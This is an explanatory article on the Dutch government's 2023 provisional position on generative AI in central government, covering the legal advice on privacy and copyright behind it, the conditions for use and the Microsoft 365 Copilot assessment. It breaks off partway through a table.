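# The Dutch government's 2023 provisional position on generative AI in central government

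## What the position is and how it came about

On 11 December 2023 Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch State Secretary for Digitalisation, sent parliament a letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van BZK, 2023), setting out a provisional position on the use of generative AI by central government organisations (the ministries and the national agencies under them). The position required a risk analysis before each use. It also ruled out, in principle, non-contracted applications (publicly available AI services used on the supplier's standard terms) such as ChatGPT, Bard and Midjourney, because these generally could not be shown to comply with privacy and copyright law. Van Huffelen's department, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (Ministerie van BZK), replaced the position in April 2025 with one covering all levels of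 government.

Official sources differ on whose position it was. In the letter, Van Huffelen calls it "mijn voorlopig standpunt" (my provisional position). A day later, Digital Government's *Preliminary position of the cabinet on Generative AI* (2023), published on the government's English-language news site, attributed it to the government as a whole. The internal paperwork fits Van Huffelen's wording better. In CIO Rijk's *Nota StassBZK inz. Kamerbrief Voorlopig standpunt voor Rijksorganisaties* (2023), a decision note of 8 December, civil servants asked Van Huffelen to approve sending the letter and mentioned no cabinet decision.

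### Terms

Van Huffelen defined generative AI as artificial intelligence that can create text, audio, images, computer code and video. She contrasted it with task-specific AI, which only analyses the data available to it. Generative AI uses existing data to produce something new, sometimes so well that people struggle to distinguish the result from human work. Her main example, ChatGPT, is a chatbot built on a large language model, a system specialised in predicting and processing text. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of data, such as data from the internet, and Van Huffelen attributed much of the legal difficulty to this training. If people can't tell which data went into a model, they can't rule out a breach of privacy or copyright. The data can also introduce bias and errors into the output.

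The rules also refer to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, in Dutch AVG), which is the EU's law on personal data, and to three kinds of assessment. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written analysis of the risks that a use of personal data poses to people, and of the measures against those risks. A pre-scan DPIA is a short first check of whether a full DPIA is needed. The IAMA is the Dutch government's impact assessment for human rights and algorithms, which covers other fundamental rights as well as privacy.

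A ministry's chief information officer (CIO) and its data protection officer both have a say in these assessments. The CIO is responsible for the ministry's information technology, and a central office, CIO Rijk, coordinates across the ministries. The data protection officer independently supervises compliance with privacy law within the ministry. The GDPR requires every public body to appoint one.

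### A question about staff shortages

The position began with questions asked in a parliamentary committee debate on 23 March 2023. The committee was discussing digital public services, including the shortage of government IT staff, with State Secretary Van Huffelen. According to the transcript, Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), Van Weerdenburg, an MP for the Party for Freedom (PVV), asked whether the government's own developers could use Copilot, an AI assistant for writing code. She cited a figure from its maker, GitHub, that developers who used it wrote code 55% faster. She also cited a forecast from research for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that the technology would affect at least a tenth of the work of about 80% of the American workforce. She asked whether Van Huffelen could run a quick scan of how AI would affect IT staff, and perhaps all government staff.

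Van Huffelen called the technology very tempting but wanted to be sure first that it did what it should. She pointed to the EU's AI legislation, then still being negotiated, which she expected to introduce a certification mark. Van Weerdenburg pressed her on whether developers could use Copilot at that moment. Van Huffelen replied that it was not forbidden ("Het is niet verboden"), so they could use it as long as they understood what they were doing. Less than nine months later, she reversed that default for tools used on a supplier's standard terms.

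The chair left the quick scan off the closing list of commitments and added it only when Van Weerdenburg noticed the omission. The quick scan had no deadline.

Parliament soon asked for something much broader. Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023), in *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski*, called on the government to develop an overall vision of the use, potential and risks of new AI products. They argued that products of great value for government work were already on the market, and that AI carried risks, "zeker binnen de overheid" (certainly within government). The House adopted the motion on 4 April 2023. Only the small Groep Van Haga voted against, according to Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023).

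In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het aan banden leggen van ChatGPT vanwege privacyzorgen*, Weerwind (2023), writing as Minister for Legal Protection and also on Van Huffelen's behalf, said that the cabinet would formulate a position on generative AI in the vision and send it to parliament before the end of the year. By December the date had moved to the first quarter of 2024. The rules for central government were issued before the vision because, according to CIO Rijk's decision note, the organisations had asked for direction.

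### The quick scan

That demand is the clearest result of the quick scan, a questionnaire that CIO Rijk sent in late April 2023 to the government's chief technology officers, the directors of its ICT agencies. CIO Rijk asked whether their organisations worked or experimented with generative AI, what it would mean for IT staff and for other staff, what opportunities and threats they saw, and what they needed to use it responsibly. Eight organisations replied in late May, including the Ministry of Justice and Security, the Ministry of Defence, the Tax Administration and Rijkswaterstaat, which manages the national roads and waterways.

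This evidence is thin. CIO Rijk's *Rapport snelle doorlichting impact generatieve AI op (IT-) overheidspersoneel* (2023) describes the scan as unscientific, without a statistical basis, possibly incomplete and possibly out of date. The final version is dated 22 November, almost six months after the replies came in. Participation was voluntary, and the report does not state how many organisations received the questionnaire, so the response rate cannot be calculated from it. The office also left the chief information officers, academic research and business experience for a later, deeper study.

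The most consequential finding was that many civil servants were already using ChatGPT and similar public tools in their daily work, to write code, summarise text or rewrite it at B1, a plain-language level. The organisations' own trials, by contrast, mostly took place in closed laboratory environments. "Many" is the impression of a handful of technology directors, and nobody counted the users, but it meant that any rule on public tools would have to change an existing habit.

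Respondents saw many potential benefits. For IT staff, they mentioned first drafts of code, debugging, software tests and service-desk chatbots. For other staff, they imagined memos generated from a few bullet points and needing only an editorial check, automatic minutes, and faster answers to freedom-of-information requests.

CIO Rijk sorted the replies into eleven themes, from labour productivity to climate, each with possible benefits and risks. Under security, law, and ethics and human rights it could fill in only the risks, and wrote "more research needed" where the benefits should have been. The risks included:

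- phishing, deepfakes and other misuse by criminals;
- leaks of personal data through careless prompts (the instructions a user types in);
- discrimination, false information and too much trust in the output;
- uncertainty about who is responsible for what a system produces;
- high consumption of electricity and water in data centres.

The risks also included doing nothing, because the government could fall behind companies and lose staff and knowledge. The list of benefits and risks is not entirely consistent, since it includes the rapid production of "copyright-free" content as a productivity benefit and copyright infringement as a legal risk. The infringement risk weighed far more in the eventual position.

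The scan did little to answer Van Weerdenburg's question. Respondents expected higher productivity in the longer term, and some thought that automating testing, security work, data labelling and monitoring could lead to job losses. In the short term they expected more work, because people would have to maintain and improve the new systems. Van Huffelen declared the question answered in her December letter, which concluded that the technology was promising and that there was a chance work would at least change, but that she could not yet say whether generative AI would relieve the shortages.

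The organisations did agree that they needed frameworks and guidelines fairly quickly. They also wanted room to experiment, reliable tools and training. A few had already begun to write guidance for their own employees.

### From Brussels guidelines to a Dutch draft

The civil servants used the European Commission's rules for its own employees, *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence*, as a model. The guidelines were signed on 24 May 2023, though the Commission's Information Management Steering Board had adopted them on 27 April, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission issues internal guidelines on using generative AI models*. They cover only tools that third parties offer publicly on the internet. The Commission assesses, case by case, the systems it develops or controls itself under its ordinary IT governance.

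The guidelines contain five rules. Staff must never enter personal data or information that is not already public. They should check every answer for bias and factual errors, and check whether it infringes intellectual property, particularly copyright. They must never copy output directly into public documents, and should never rely on these tools for critical and time-sensitive work.

The Commission let its staff use ChatGPT under rules of conduct. An interdepartmental group in The Hague adopted the scope of the Commission's guidelines, "online available" tools, but its draft advised against using online generative AI in central government for the time being, unless suppliers met the legal requirements. The draft's wording survives in *Concept-standpunt gebruik online generatieve AI Rijksoverheid* (2023), the letter of 11 October in which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (Data Protection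 Authority), the Dutch privacy regulator, commented on it. Under the draft, permission depended on the supplier's compliance rather than the user's conduct. Officials can keep personal data out of prompts, as they must under the Commission's first rule, but they have no influence over how a company collected its training data.

The draft then went through three rounds of advice. First, the ministries' data protection officers jointly asked how far "online available" generative AI complied with the GDPR. The Ministry of the Interior then asked the state advocate what existing law allowed. The state advocate is Pels Rijcken, a private law firm that advises and represents the Dutch state. The Data Protection Authority gave its advice last. Both outside advisers raised serious doubts about privacy, and the state advocate also addressed copyright.

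Van Huffelen dropped the word "online" and extended the position to all generative AI. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had pointed out that an organisation can run models such as Llama 2 or Stable Diffusion on its own servers, where the same legal requirements apply, including those on how the developer trained the model. The main distinction became whether the government had a contract with the supplier.

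CIO Rijk also asked ministries and agencies for written comments on the letter. Some ministries wanted room to experiment and exceptions for certain purposes, and the office reported in its decision note that it had added both. The position opens by encouraging innovation and experiments, and a footnote allows statutory or justified exceptions in areas such as national security, criminal investigation, law enforcement, defence and intelligence. However, the position also applies to experimental use, which the Data Protection Authority had insisted on.

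### Legal status

The document is a policy letter, a common way for Dutch ministers to inform parliament. Parliament did not vote on it, and it creates no offence and names no penalty. Van Huffelen wrote that it was "geen categorisch verbod" (no categorical ban) and that it repeated existing law: the GDPR, copyright law, the act on judicial and criminal records, the general principles of good administration and fundamental rights. She said it set a framework for using the technology without denying its use. A later government account, by Rijksoverheid, reversed the emphasis and summarised the position as permission to use generative AI that complies with the law. Both descriptions are fair to the text, but the practical message to officials in December 2023 was to stop using tools such as ChatGPT unless someone could demonstrate compliance.

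The Data Protection Authority recommended that the ministry make the position a binding framework, because the draft's "advise against" seemed to leave organisations free to deviate. It noted that the ministry could do this under a decree on the coordination of organisation, operations and information systems in central government. Van Huffelen adopted the stronger wording "in principle not permitted", but her letter does not invoke the decree. The letter's authority over other ministries therefore rests largely on the laws it refers to, which already bind them.

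The position goes slightly beyond existing law, despite the claim that it only repeats it. The GDPR requires a full DPIA where a use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. Van Huffelen asked for at least a pre-scan before every use, together with an assessment of the algorithm and advice from two officials. Those steps take time and staff. Yet CIO Rijk gave the same claim as its reason for not carrying out an implementation test, the usual check of whether organisations can put a policy into practice. When the requirement took effect, nobody had worked out what resources a separate risk analysis for each use would require.

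Van Huffelen called the position provisional because she still had to align it with the government-wide vision and the technology was changing quickly. She thought a definitive position would make sense only after organisations had gained experience with responsible use and after a broader ethical discussion. She also left open in which areas of government work generative AI would be acceptable, since that needed more research. She promised a next version as part of the vision in early 2024 and a review at the end of that year. The review led to the 2025 position. Ministerie van BZK's *Beslisnota Overheidsbreed standpunt inzet generatieve AI* (2025), a decision note of 5 March, describes a joint process with provinces, municipalities and water authorities to recalibrate the 2023 rules. Ministerie van BZK (2025) presented the outcome on 22 April.

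## The legal advice behind the position

The two outside advisers, the state advocate and the Data Protection Authority, dated their opinions 10 and 11 October 2023 respectively. Both wanted officials to be very cautious with public AI tools. They differed on the law. The state advocate thought a developer could build such a tool lawfully, while the Data Protection Authority doubted that developers had done so.

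The longer opinion, the Landsadvocaat's *Gebruik generatieve AI-tools* (2023), runs to 45 pages. The Ministry of the Interior had asked whether central government organisations, or others working for them, could legally use generative AI available online, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, given the GDPR, the Copyright Act and any other legislation in force.

The state advocate had little time and narrowed the question. After a meeting with the ministry on 5 September, the lawyers assumed that officials would use the tools only for office work, such as looking up information, making images for presentations and improving their own texts. They looked only at tools available online, and did not examine their use in exercising powers that belong exclusively to government, such as taking administrative decisions or investigating crimes. Van Huffelen's position also covers public tasks and contracted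 applications, so the state advocate did not analyse a good part of what it covers.

### Personal data

The lawyers found nothing in the GDPR that fundamentally rules out developing or using generative AI. The regulation requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and they thought a developer could have one for training data scraped (copied automatically) from websites. Their main example came from Italy, where the privacy regulator, the Garante, objected in spring 2023 to OpenAI using its contract with users to justify the training of ChatGPT. OpenAI switched to another basis, "legitimate interest". The Garante provisionally accepted this while its inquiry continued, partly because OpenAI had made it easier for people to exercise their privacy rights. This is a weak precedent because it is a provisional decision by one regulator.

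The GDPR's other requirements looked harder to meet. Developers must tell people that they hold their data, collect no more than they need, keep the data accurate, and correct or erase it on request. It is very difficult to inform everyone whose data has been scraped. Personal data can also become so entangled with a model that a developer can't remove it without damaging the model. The lawyers thought only substantial investment in technical and organisational measures would solve these problems.

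Sensitive data, such as information about health or sexual orientation, need a further justification. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this category includes data that reveal something sensitive only by deduction, such as the name of someone's partner. Scraped training data therefore very probably contain sensitive information, and asking everyone concerned for explicit consent is practically impossible.

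The GDPR puts the main duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use personal data. According to the Landsadvocaat, the user is the controller for any personal data in a prompt, so the government is responsible when an official pastes a citizen's letter into a chatbot. The supplier is in principle the controller for personal data that the model generates, and for data the supplier uses to monitor and maintain the model. If the official then copies the generated data into a memo, the user will usually be responsible for that further use.

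### The legitimate-interest test

For office work, the state advocate considered whether the government could itself rely on legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. This requires an organisation to meet three conditions, all of them together:

1. The organisation, or a third party, has a legitimate interest.
2. It needs to use the personal data to serve that interest.
3. The interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

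The lawyers saw little difficulty in meeting the first two conditions. Higher productivity or better quality can be a legitimate interest, and a ministry could argue that it needs the data if it can't reasonably achieve the gain in another way. That reading of the second condition is generous, because an official who wants to shorten a letter can often remove the names first.

The third condition caused most of the difficulty. The lawyers considered four factors, namely what people can reasonably expect, whether they can exercise their rights, how seriously the use interferes with those rights, and what safeguards the organisation has. Generative AI tools often gave people only limited means of exercising their rights. The lawyers also doubted whether citizens expected officials to enter their data into a public chatbot. They thought the technology was not yet familiar enough to assume this,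 although the rapid adoption of ChatGPT suggested that it soon would be. That inference is questionable, because someone who uses ChatGPT at home doesn't necessarily expect a ministry to put their file into it. For the time being, the government would have to actively tell citizens what it was doing.

The lawyers concluded that legitimate interest was "not excluded" as a legal basis for office use. The supplier would have to take sufficient protective measures, the government would have to be able to judge whether those measures worked, and citizens would have to know about the use. If the output contained personal data, the legal basis would fail unless both the supplier and the government also had ways to verify that data's accuracy.

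The same lawyers were blunter in their summary, writing that in most cases officials would have no legal basis for entering personal data. The conditions probably explain the difference. An official using a public tool on standard terms can rarely meet them, because the official has little means of judging what the supplier does to protect people.

The opinion is stricter on public tasks, meaning work that follows from a statutory duty. The GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interest when they perform such tasks, so the legal basis has to come from the legislation that assigns the task. The state advocate expected this legislation to provide a sufficient basis only in exceptional cases, which organisations would have to assess one by one. The same applied to using personal data from the output. For sensitive data, officials would mostly have no exemption. The state advocate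 strongly advised against using generative AI with police data, because the Police Data Act exhaustively sets out who may use such data and for what purposes.

### Copyright

Large-scale web scraping almost certainly involves copying protected works. Copyright lawyers generally assume that training a model on those works counts as reproduction, for which a developer needs either permission or a statutory exception. The state advocate thought it unlikely that developers had permission from every rightholder, given the number of works involved.

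That left the exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text and data. The EU introduced it in a 2019 directive, and for commercial developers the Dutch version is Article 15o of the Copyright Act. A developer may use the exception only if it has lawful access to the work, which rules out getting around a paywall, and if the rightholder has not reserved the rights, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website.

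Outsiders could not check any of this, because developers did not disclose which works they had used. As far as the lawyers knew, no court had yet ruled explicitly on whether scraping for generative AI was allowed. They pointed to pending lawsuits, including one by Getty Images against the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and concluded that there was a realistic chance of infringement during development.

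A user is not automatically liable for copyright infringement by the developer. The Landsadvocaat knew of no case in which a rightholder had held an end user or an employer liable for AI output. But rightholders might later make claims against large users, arguing that these users profit from infringement on a large scale, and the Dutch state would be a large user. The output can also infringe copyright if it is too close to an existing work. A user who doesn't know what the model was trained on can't easily check this.

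Suppliers' standard terms increased both risks. OpenAI made users responsible for their content and required them to indemnify the company against claims arising from their use. The terms also gave users no enforceable right to find out which works a developer had used. The lawyers concluded that users could not, in practice, fully judge beforehand whether their use was lawful.

Some terms were awkward for a government in other ways. OpenAI did not allow its models to be used for high-risk government decision-making, including in law enforcement, migration and asylum. Midjourney claimed a perpetual, irrevocable licence to the text and images that users entered.

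The state advocate made three recommendations, each a fallback for the one before it:

1. Do not use online generative AI until the competent regulators give further guidance or legislators add new rules. The lawyers mentioned the Data Protection Authority and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which Europe's privacy regulators work together.
2. Otherwise, allow it only under strict conditions, with technical and organisational measures that prevent staff from entering personal data or confidential information.
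3. At the very least, allow only specific online tools that exclude the additional legal risks.

The lawyers advised the government to adopt the European Commission's staff rules, or something similar, if it did permit some use. They also suggested talking to suppliers such as Microsoft about a guarantee that using a tool would not infringe other people's rights. This brief suggestion is the closest the opinion comes to the distinction between contracted and non-contracted applications, on which Van Huffelen later based her position.

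### The regulator's objections

The Data Protection Authority confined its letter to personal data and was more pessimistic. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that it was seriously concerned about how organisations using generative AI handled such data, and named four risks:

- Developers may have obtained their training data unlawfully, because they are unlikely to have a legal basis for scraping personal data.
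- Developers do not verify the text they collect, so a model may process incorrect information about people.
- Erasing or correcting someone's data may be difficult or impossible, because the model has no explicit link between the person and the data.
- Nothing stops users from entering or requesting personal data, and there is little insight into what then happens to the data.

The data protection authority and the state advocate disagreed about scraping, and part of their disagreement predated ChatGPT. The state advocate believed that a purely commercial interest could be legitimate under the GDPR, and acknowledged in a footnote that the authority took a different view. Neither had established whether any particular model was lawful. The authority had asked OpenAI to explain how ChatGPT handled personal data, and that investigation was still running.

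The authority illustrated the risk with the example of a personnel officer who asks a chatbot to summarise each job applicant's strengths and weaknesses from their CV and letter. The answers may look neutral but still reflect prejudices or gaps in the training data, where certain names may, for instance, never appear alongside certain professions. The officer would struggle to explain a choice made with the chatbot's help, and a rejected candidate's right to challenge the decision in court could become meaningless in practice. Recruitment is internal office work, the category in which the state advocate had seen the most legal room for using generative AI. The division between office work and public tasks helps to identify the legal basis, but it is a poor measure of how much harm a tool can do.

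The authority then reviewed the civil servants' draft, which used the wording "discourage, unless". It supported the draft's direction but objected on five points. The table compares these objections with the text that the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (BZK) sent to parliament in December.

| Objection to the draft | Final text | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| "Online" is unclear and leaves questions about models that run locally or that the government builds itself | Covers all generative AI, including open-source applications | Yes |
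| Experiments must also comply with the law, and the position should make this clear | Applies explicitly to pilots and test environments | Yes |
| The ministry should explain why the position covers only central government | Keeps the limit without explaining it, and promises talks with other public authorities | No |
| "Discourage, unless" leaves room to deviate; a binding framework should state that use is not allowed | Describes non-contracted applications as "in principle not permitted", without a binding framework | Partly |
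| The draft considers only current law, while the coming AI Act and the risk of discrimination call for more caution | Treats the AI Act as a follow-up step and requires an assessment of the algorithm | Partly |

In its fourth objection, the authority asked for a binding framework and an outright ban. It also wanted the ministry to allow exceptions only where every party involved properly fulfilled its duty of accountability, the GDPR's requirement that organisations can demonstrate their compliance.

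Van Huffelen followed this last request closely. The draft had required only suppliers to comply, but under the final text both the supplier and the user must demonstrably comply.

Her ban, however, has two qualifiers. It applies "in principle" because, as she explained in a footnote, some suppliers of non-contracted applications might be able to comply with the law. It is also limited to cases in which there is a risk of breaking the law, which brings back much of the room for interpretation that the authority had warned about. An official who sees no legal risk in asking ChatGPT for a presentation title could conclude that the ban doesn't apply, and so never ask for proof of compliance. The ban's wording allows that reading, although the separate requirement of a risk analysis before each use makes it harder to defend.

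The position was also milder than the state advocate's first recommendation, since Van Huffelen did not wait for regulators or legislators and encouraged experiments. She did not adopt the second recommendation either, since the position has no general rule that technical measures must keep personal data out of prompts. The position is closest to the third recommendation, which would allow only tools without the additional legal risks.

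For public tools, the practical difference from the first recommendation was small. A ministry that wanted to use the exception had to show that the supplier complied with copyright law, and the state advocate had just explained that users could not get the information needed to do so. The restrictions eased mainly for contracted applications, where the government could negotiate about data and training. That distinction is reasonable, but a contract can't change how a company collected its training data years earlier.

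### Later developments

The guidance that the state advocate had wanted to wait for began to arrive a year after the position. On 17 December 2024, at the request of the Irish privacy authority, the European regulators adopted the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). They accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis both for developing a model and for using it, and confirmed the three-step test. They were stricter about necessity than the state advocate, saying that an organisation has to ask whether it could pursue its interest in a less intrusive way and that regulators should look closely at the amount of personal data involved.

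The board also addressed whether a trained model itself contains personal data, a question the state advocate had left aside. Regulators have to decide this case by case, and may treat a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set or obtain it through queries.

If a ministry uses another company's model that still contains personal data, the EDPB expects it to have made an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. The ministry should consider factors such as where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement, and should look more closely as the risks of its own use increase. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of using it. The EDPB's view supports Van Huffelen's decision to make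 users as well as suppliers answerable, though an assessment in proportion to the risk is a lighter burden than demonstrating the supplier's full compliance.

The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also became more positive. In May 2025 it opened a consultation on *GDPR preconditions for generative AI*, and in February 2026 it published its final vision, *Verantwoord vooruit*. In 2023 it had thought a legal basis for scraping personal data unlikely, but it now considered that generative AI could be developed and used lawfully under the GDPR. It still saw difficulties and announced a fuller legal analysis for 2026. It also said that regulators had yet to work out further positions on lawful use at European level.

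Copyright remains less settled. The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice is a dispute between the publisher Like Company and Google over the chatbot Gemini. A Budapest court referred it in April 2025. Advocate General Szpunar gave the Court his non-binding advice on 3 November 2026 (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation after that date.

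Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing indicated that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He still gave provisional views on them. Like the Dutch lawyers, he thought that training involves reproducing protected works. He also saw no conflict between the exception for text and data mining and the normal exploitation of works, and no unreasonable prejudice to rightholders. If the Court agrees, developers that respect reservations of rights will be in a stronger position, but a user would still have to find out whether a particular developer had done so.

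The EU court adviser saw more danger in the answers a chatbot gives after retrieving news articles from the web. He said Gemini's use of publishers' articles in this way may break copyright rules (Reuters, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, 2026). According to Rijo (*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, 2026), this can happen when an answer lets readers skip the article or when the system scrapes past a paywall, but the facts themselves remain free to use. This supports the state advocate's concern about infringing output. But the case is against a provider and concerns the rights of press publishers, so the judgment may not settle whether a ministry is liable when an official copies such an answer into a document.

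## The conditions for using generative AI

Van Huffelen turned the advice into eight bullet points (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2023). Several depend on one another, so an organisation has to work through them in a fairly fixed order.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the use | A task and a tool | One specific case | Not specified |
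| 2. Assess the risks | The case | A pre-scan or full DPIA, and an algorithm assessment such as the IAMA | Not specified |
| 3. Ask for advice | Both assessments | Advice from the CIO and the data protection officer | Nobody; both only advise |
| 4. Check the law | Assessments and advice | A conclusion on whether the use is lawful | Not specified |
| 5. Check the supplier | A contract or standard terms | An agreement that meets the government's purchasing terms or, without a contract, proof of compliance | Not specified |
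| 6. Inform staff | Training or guidelines | Employees who know how to use the tool responsibly | Not specified |

### From a proposed use to a decision

The risk analysis is required "per unieke casus" (for each unique case), so a ministry that has assessed a chatbot for rewriting web pages needs a new analysis before using it on job applications. Van Huffelen did not define a unique case, so it is unclear whether two departments that both want to shorten memos have one case or two. CIO Rijk is responsible for preventing duplicate analyses and drawing lessons for all of central government, but the conditions don't require anyone to send it their results.

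A pre-scan is enough unless it points to a high risk. The words "such as" allow an organisation to use a method other than the IAMA for the algorithm assessment. The two assessments have to identify the risks and the measures that reduce them. Van Huffelen set no threshold for how much risk may remain.

The organisation then submits the results to the CIO and the data protection officer before it starts using the tool. CIO Rijk's decision note had described this step only as sharing the results. The final wording calls for the two officials' advice, but gives neither the power to approve or block a use. Van Huffelen named no approving authority and no sanction for ignoring the advice. Presumably the manager responsible for the work decides. The GDPR provides a stronger check if a DPIA shows a high risk that the organisation can't reduce, because the organisation must then consult the Data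 Protection Authority before it begins.

A contracted application must also meet ARBIT-2022, the central government's general terms for IT agreements, and a ministry's own purchasing terms where those take precedence. In the same letter, Van Huffelen promised to tighten the purchasing terms that public authorities share, which suggests she thought the existing terms were inadequate for generative AI.

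The last condition, on informing employees, has the weakest wording. Most of the others are worded as obligations, while this one is described only as "van belang" (important). In its note, CIO Rijk calls it a recommendation. The central guide for employees did not exist yet, so an organisation that wanted to begin in December 2023 had to write its own.

### Why a contract matters

Van Huffelen separated contracted from non-contracted applications because a contract strongly affects which risks an organisation can limit. Someone who uses a free chatbot must either accept the standard terms or not use it. A customer with a contract can negotiate what happens to the data they enter and ask for guarantees about where the training data came from.

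Control over entered data matters because suppliers may reuse it. According to the Landsadvocaat, OpenAI used people's input to retrain ChatGPT after its release. Van Huffelen warned that such reuse could unintentionally make sensitive information public.

A contract can also change the supplier's legal role. Under the GDPR, a "processor" handles personal data on behalf of the controller and under the controller's responsibility. A supplier is more likely to count as a processor when the customer gives it more detailed instructions and supervises it more closely. A ministry has very little ability to instruct or supervise the supplier of a free online tool.

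A business version of a chatbot that a ministry has bought under an agreement counts as contracted, even if the free version does not. Models that the government builds itself also count as contracted, since it can set conditions for their training data and use. A paid individual subscription on standard terms is harder to classify, but it seems to belong with the free tools because its terms are not negotiated. Software that a ministry already has can also gain new AI functions. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed to this trend in October 2023, citing Microsoft's search engine Bing and Google's Gmail.

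Van Huffelen acknowledged that her distinction did not cover everything. In doubtful cases, organisations should act in the spirit of the position by doing a risk analysis and checking the law.

### The rule on ChatGPT, Bard and Midjourney

Central government organisations are "in principle" not allowed to use non-contracted generative AI applications where there is a risk of breaking the law, unless both the supplier and the user demonstrably comply with it.

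"In principle" adds little, because the "unless" clause already covers suppliers that might be able to comply. An official could still read it as allowing other exceptions, such as for urgent work.

How much the ban covers depends largely on its phrase about risk. An official who thinks that a harmless prompt falls outside the ban assumes that the risk comes from what people type. If it comes from the tool itself, because nobody knows whether the developer trained it lawfully, every prompt carries some risk and the ban covers almost every use. In the preceding sentence, Van Huffelen wrote that these tools generally don't demonstrably comply with privacy and copyright law, which supports the stricter reading. But under that reading, it is hard to see why she limited the ban to certain cases. She also didn't specify how large the risk must be or who judges it.

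The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the tool. A supplier that obeys the law but won't disclose its training data fails this condition. A careful official also fails it if the supplier can't prove its own compliance, because both have to comply. Van Huffelen did not specify who should receive the proof or what would be sufficient. It could be a supplier's statement, an independent audit or a regulator's finding, which differ greatly in how much they prove.

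### Scope, exceptions and open source

The position covers internal operations, such as personnel and finance, as well as public tasks and experiments. It also applies when an outside party uses generative AI to supply a product or service to a central government organisation, so the rule still covers a consultancy that runs a ministry's report through ChatGPT on its own computers. The rule is harder to enforce in such cases, because a ministry would have to ask its contractors which tools they use.

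The footnote allows "statutory or justified" exceptions when an organisation weighs interests in areas such as national security and defence. It doesn't exempt whole organisations, so the Ministry of Defence's personnel department, for example, would struggle to invoke it for ordinary office work. But the list of areas is open-ended, and Van Huffelen did not explain what makes a non-statutory exception justified. Mistakes in some of these areas can do serious harm.

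Open-source applications, whose code others can inspect and adapt, have to meet the same conditions. Van Huffelen preferred them because of the Open Government Act, the Dutch law on public access to government information, and to encourage transparency. Running such a model on the government's own servers can also keep prompts away from an outside supplier. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens saw a disadvantage in free availability, because a model that processes personal data unlawfully then does so in many places at once, and a correction may not reach everyone who has a copy. Published code also doesn't necessarily reveal the training data.

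### A worked example

In this invented example, set in January 2024, an official at a national agency wants to summarise citizens' letters objecting to the agency's decisions. The official first considers the free version of ChatGPT.

1. **The use.** The case is "summarising objection letters for the person who handles them". Dealing with objections is a statutory duty, so this is a public task rather than office work.
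2. **The assessments.** The letters contain names and addresses, and often details about health or debts. The pre-scan therefore points to a full DPIA. The algorithm assessment has to consider what happens if a summary omits a citizen's best argument, and whether the tool handles letters in poor Dutch as well as it handles letters from lawyers.
3. **The advice.** The CIO and the data protection officer would probably both advise against it. The agency is responsible for the personal data that its official enters, and it can't control what OpenAI does with them.
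4. **The law.** The state advocate expected the law behind a public task to allow such data entry only in exceptional cases. The agency would have to show that this is one of them, and would need a further justification for the health data.
5. **The supplier.** There is a clear risk of breaking the law, and neither side can demonstrate compliance. The ban applies.
6. **The staff.** The agency never gets this far. Its only message to staff should be not to paste objection letters into ChatGPT.

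Even with the names removed, an account of a rejected benefit, a divorce and an illness may identify the person who wrote it, and the doubts about copyright would remain.

The official then proposes a contracted tool for the same task. The questions about fair treatment remain, because a contract doesn't stop a model from leaving out an argument. The agency could require the case handler to read the original letter as well, although that would use up much of the time saved. The DPIA looks better because the contract can forbid the supplier to train on the letters, limit how long it keeps them and make it a processor that follows the agency's instructions.

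The CIO and the data protection officer now have something concrete to assess, but they may still disagree about the legal basis, which the state advocate had examined only for online tools. The agency could argue that a tool under its own control is another means of carrying out its duty, like the system in which it stores the letters. Whether that argument is strong enough depends on the legislation behind the task and on how sensitive the letters are. If the agency accepts the argument, the contract still has to meet ARBIT-2022 and the case handlers need instructions. Someone then has to give approval, but the position doesn't specify who.

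### The contracted route in practice: Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how demanding this route can be. It is an assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs that can also search an organisation's own files. SLM Rijk, an office at the Ministry of Justice and Security, manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft and other large suppliers. In December 2024 it published a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Copilot with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions. The DPIA was meant to help organisations make their own, according to Microsoft's public sector lead, de Ranitz, in *Microsoft Update*. Each use still needed its own risk analysis.

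The first result came in SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo of 18 December. It reported four high risks and concluded that organisations could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the rules, mainly because Microsoft was not open enough about how it handled personal data. SLM Rijk had repeatedly asked for measures and suggested some itself, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments.

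*IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a summary by the municipalities' information security service (Informatiebeveiligingsdienst), describes the four risks. *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), which the consultancy Privacy Company made for SURF, later gave new ratings. It covers only the paid education licences.

| High risk in December 2024 | Problem | Rating in September 2025 |
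|---|---|---|
| Access to one's own data | Microsoft gave users incomplete and incomprehensible answers about the data it held on their use | Low |
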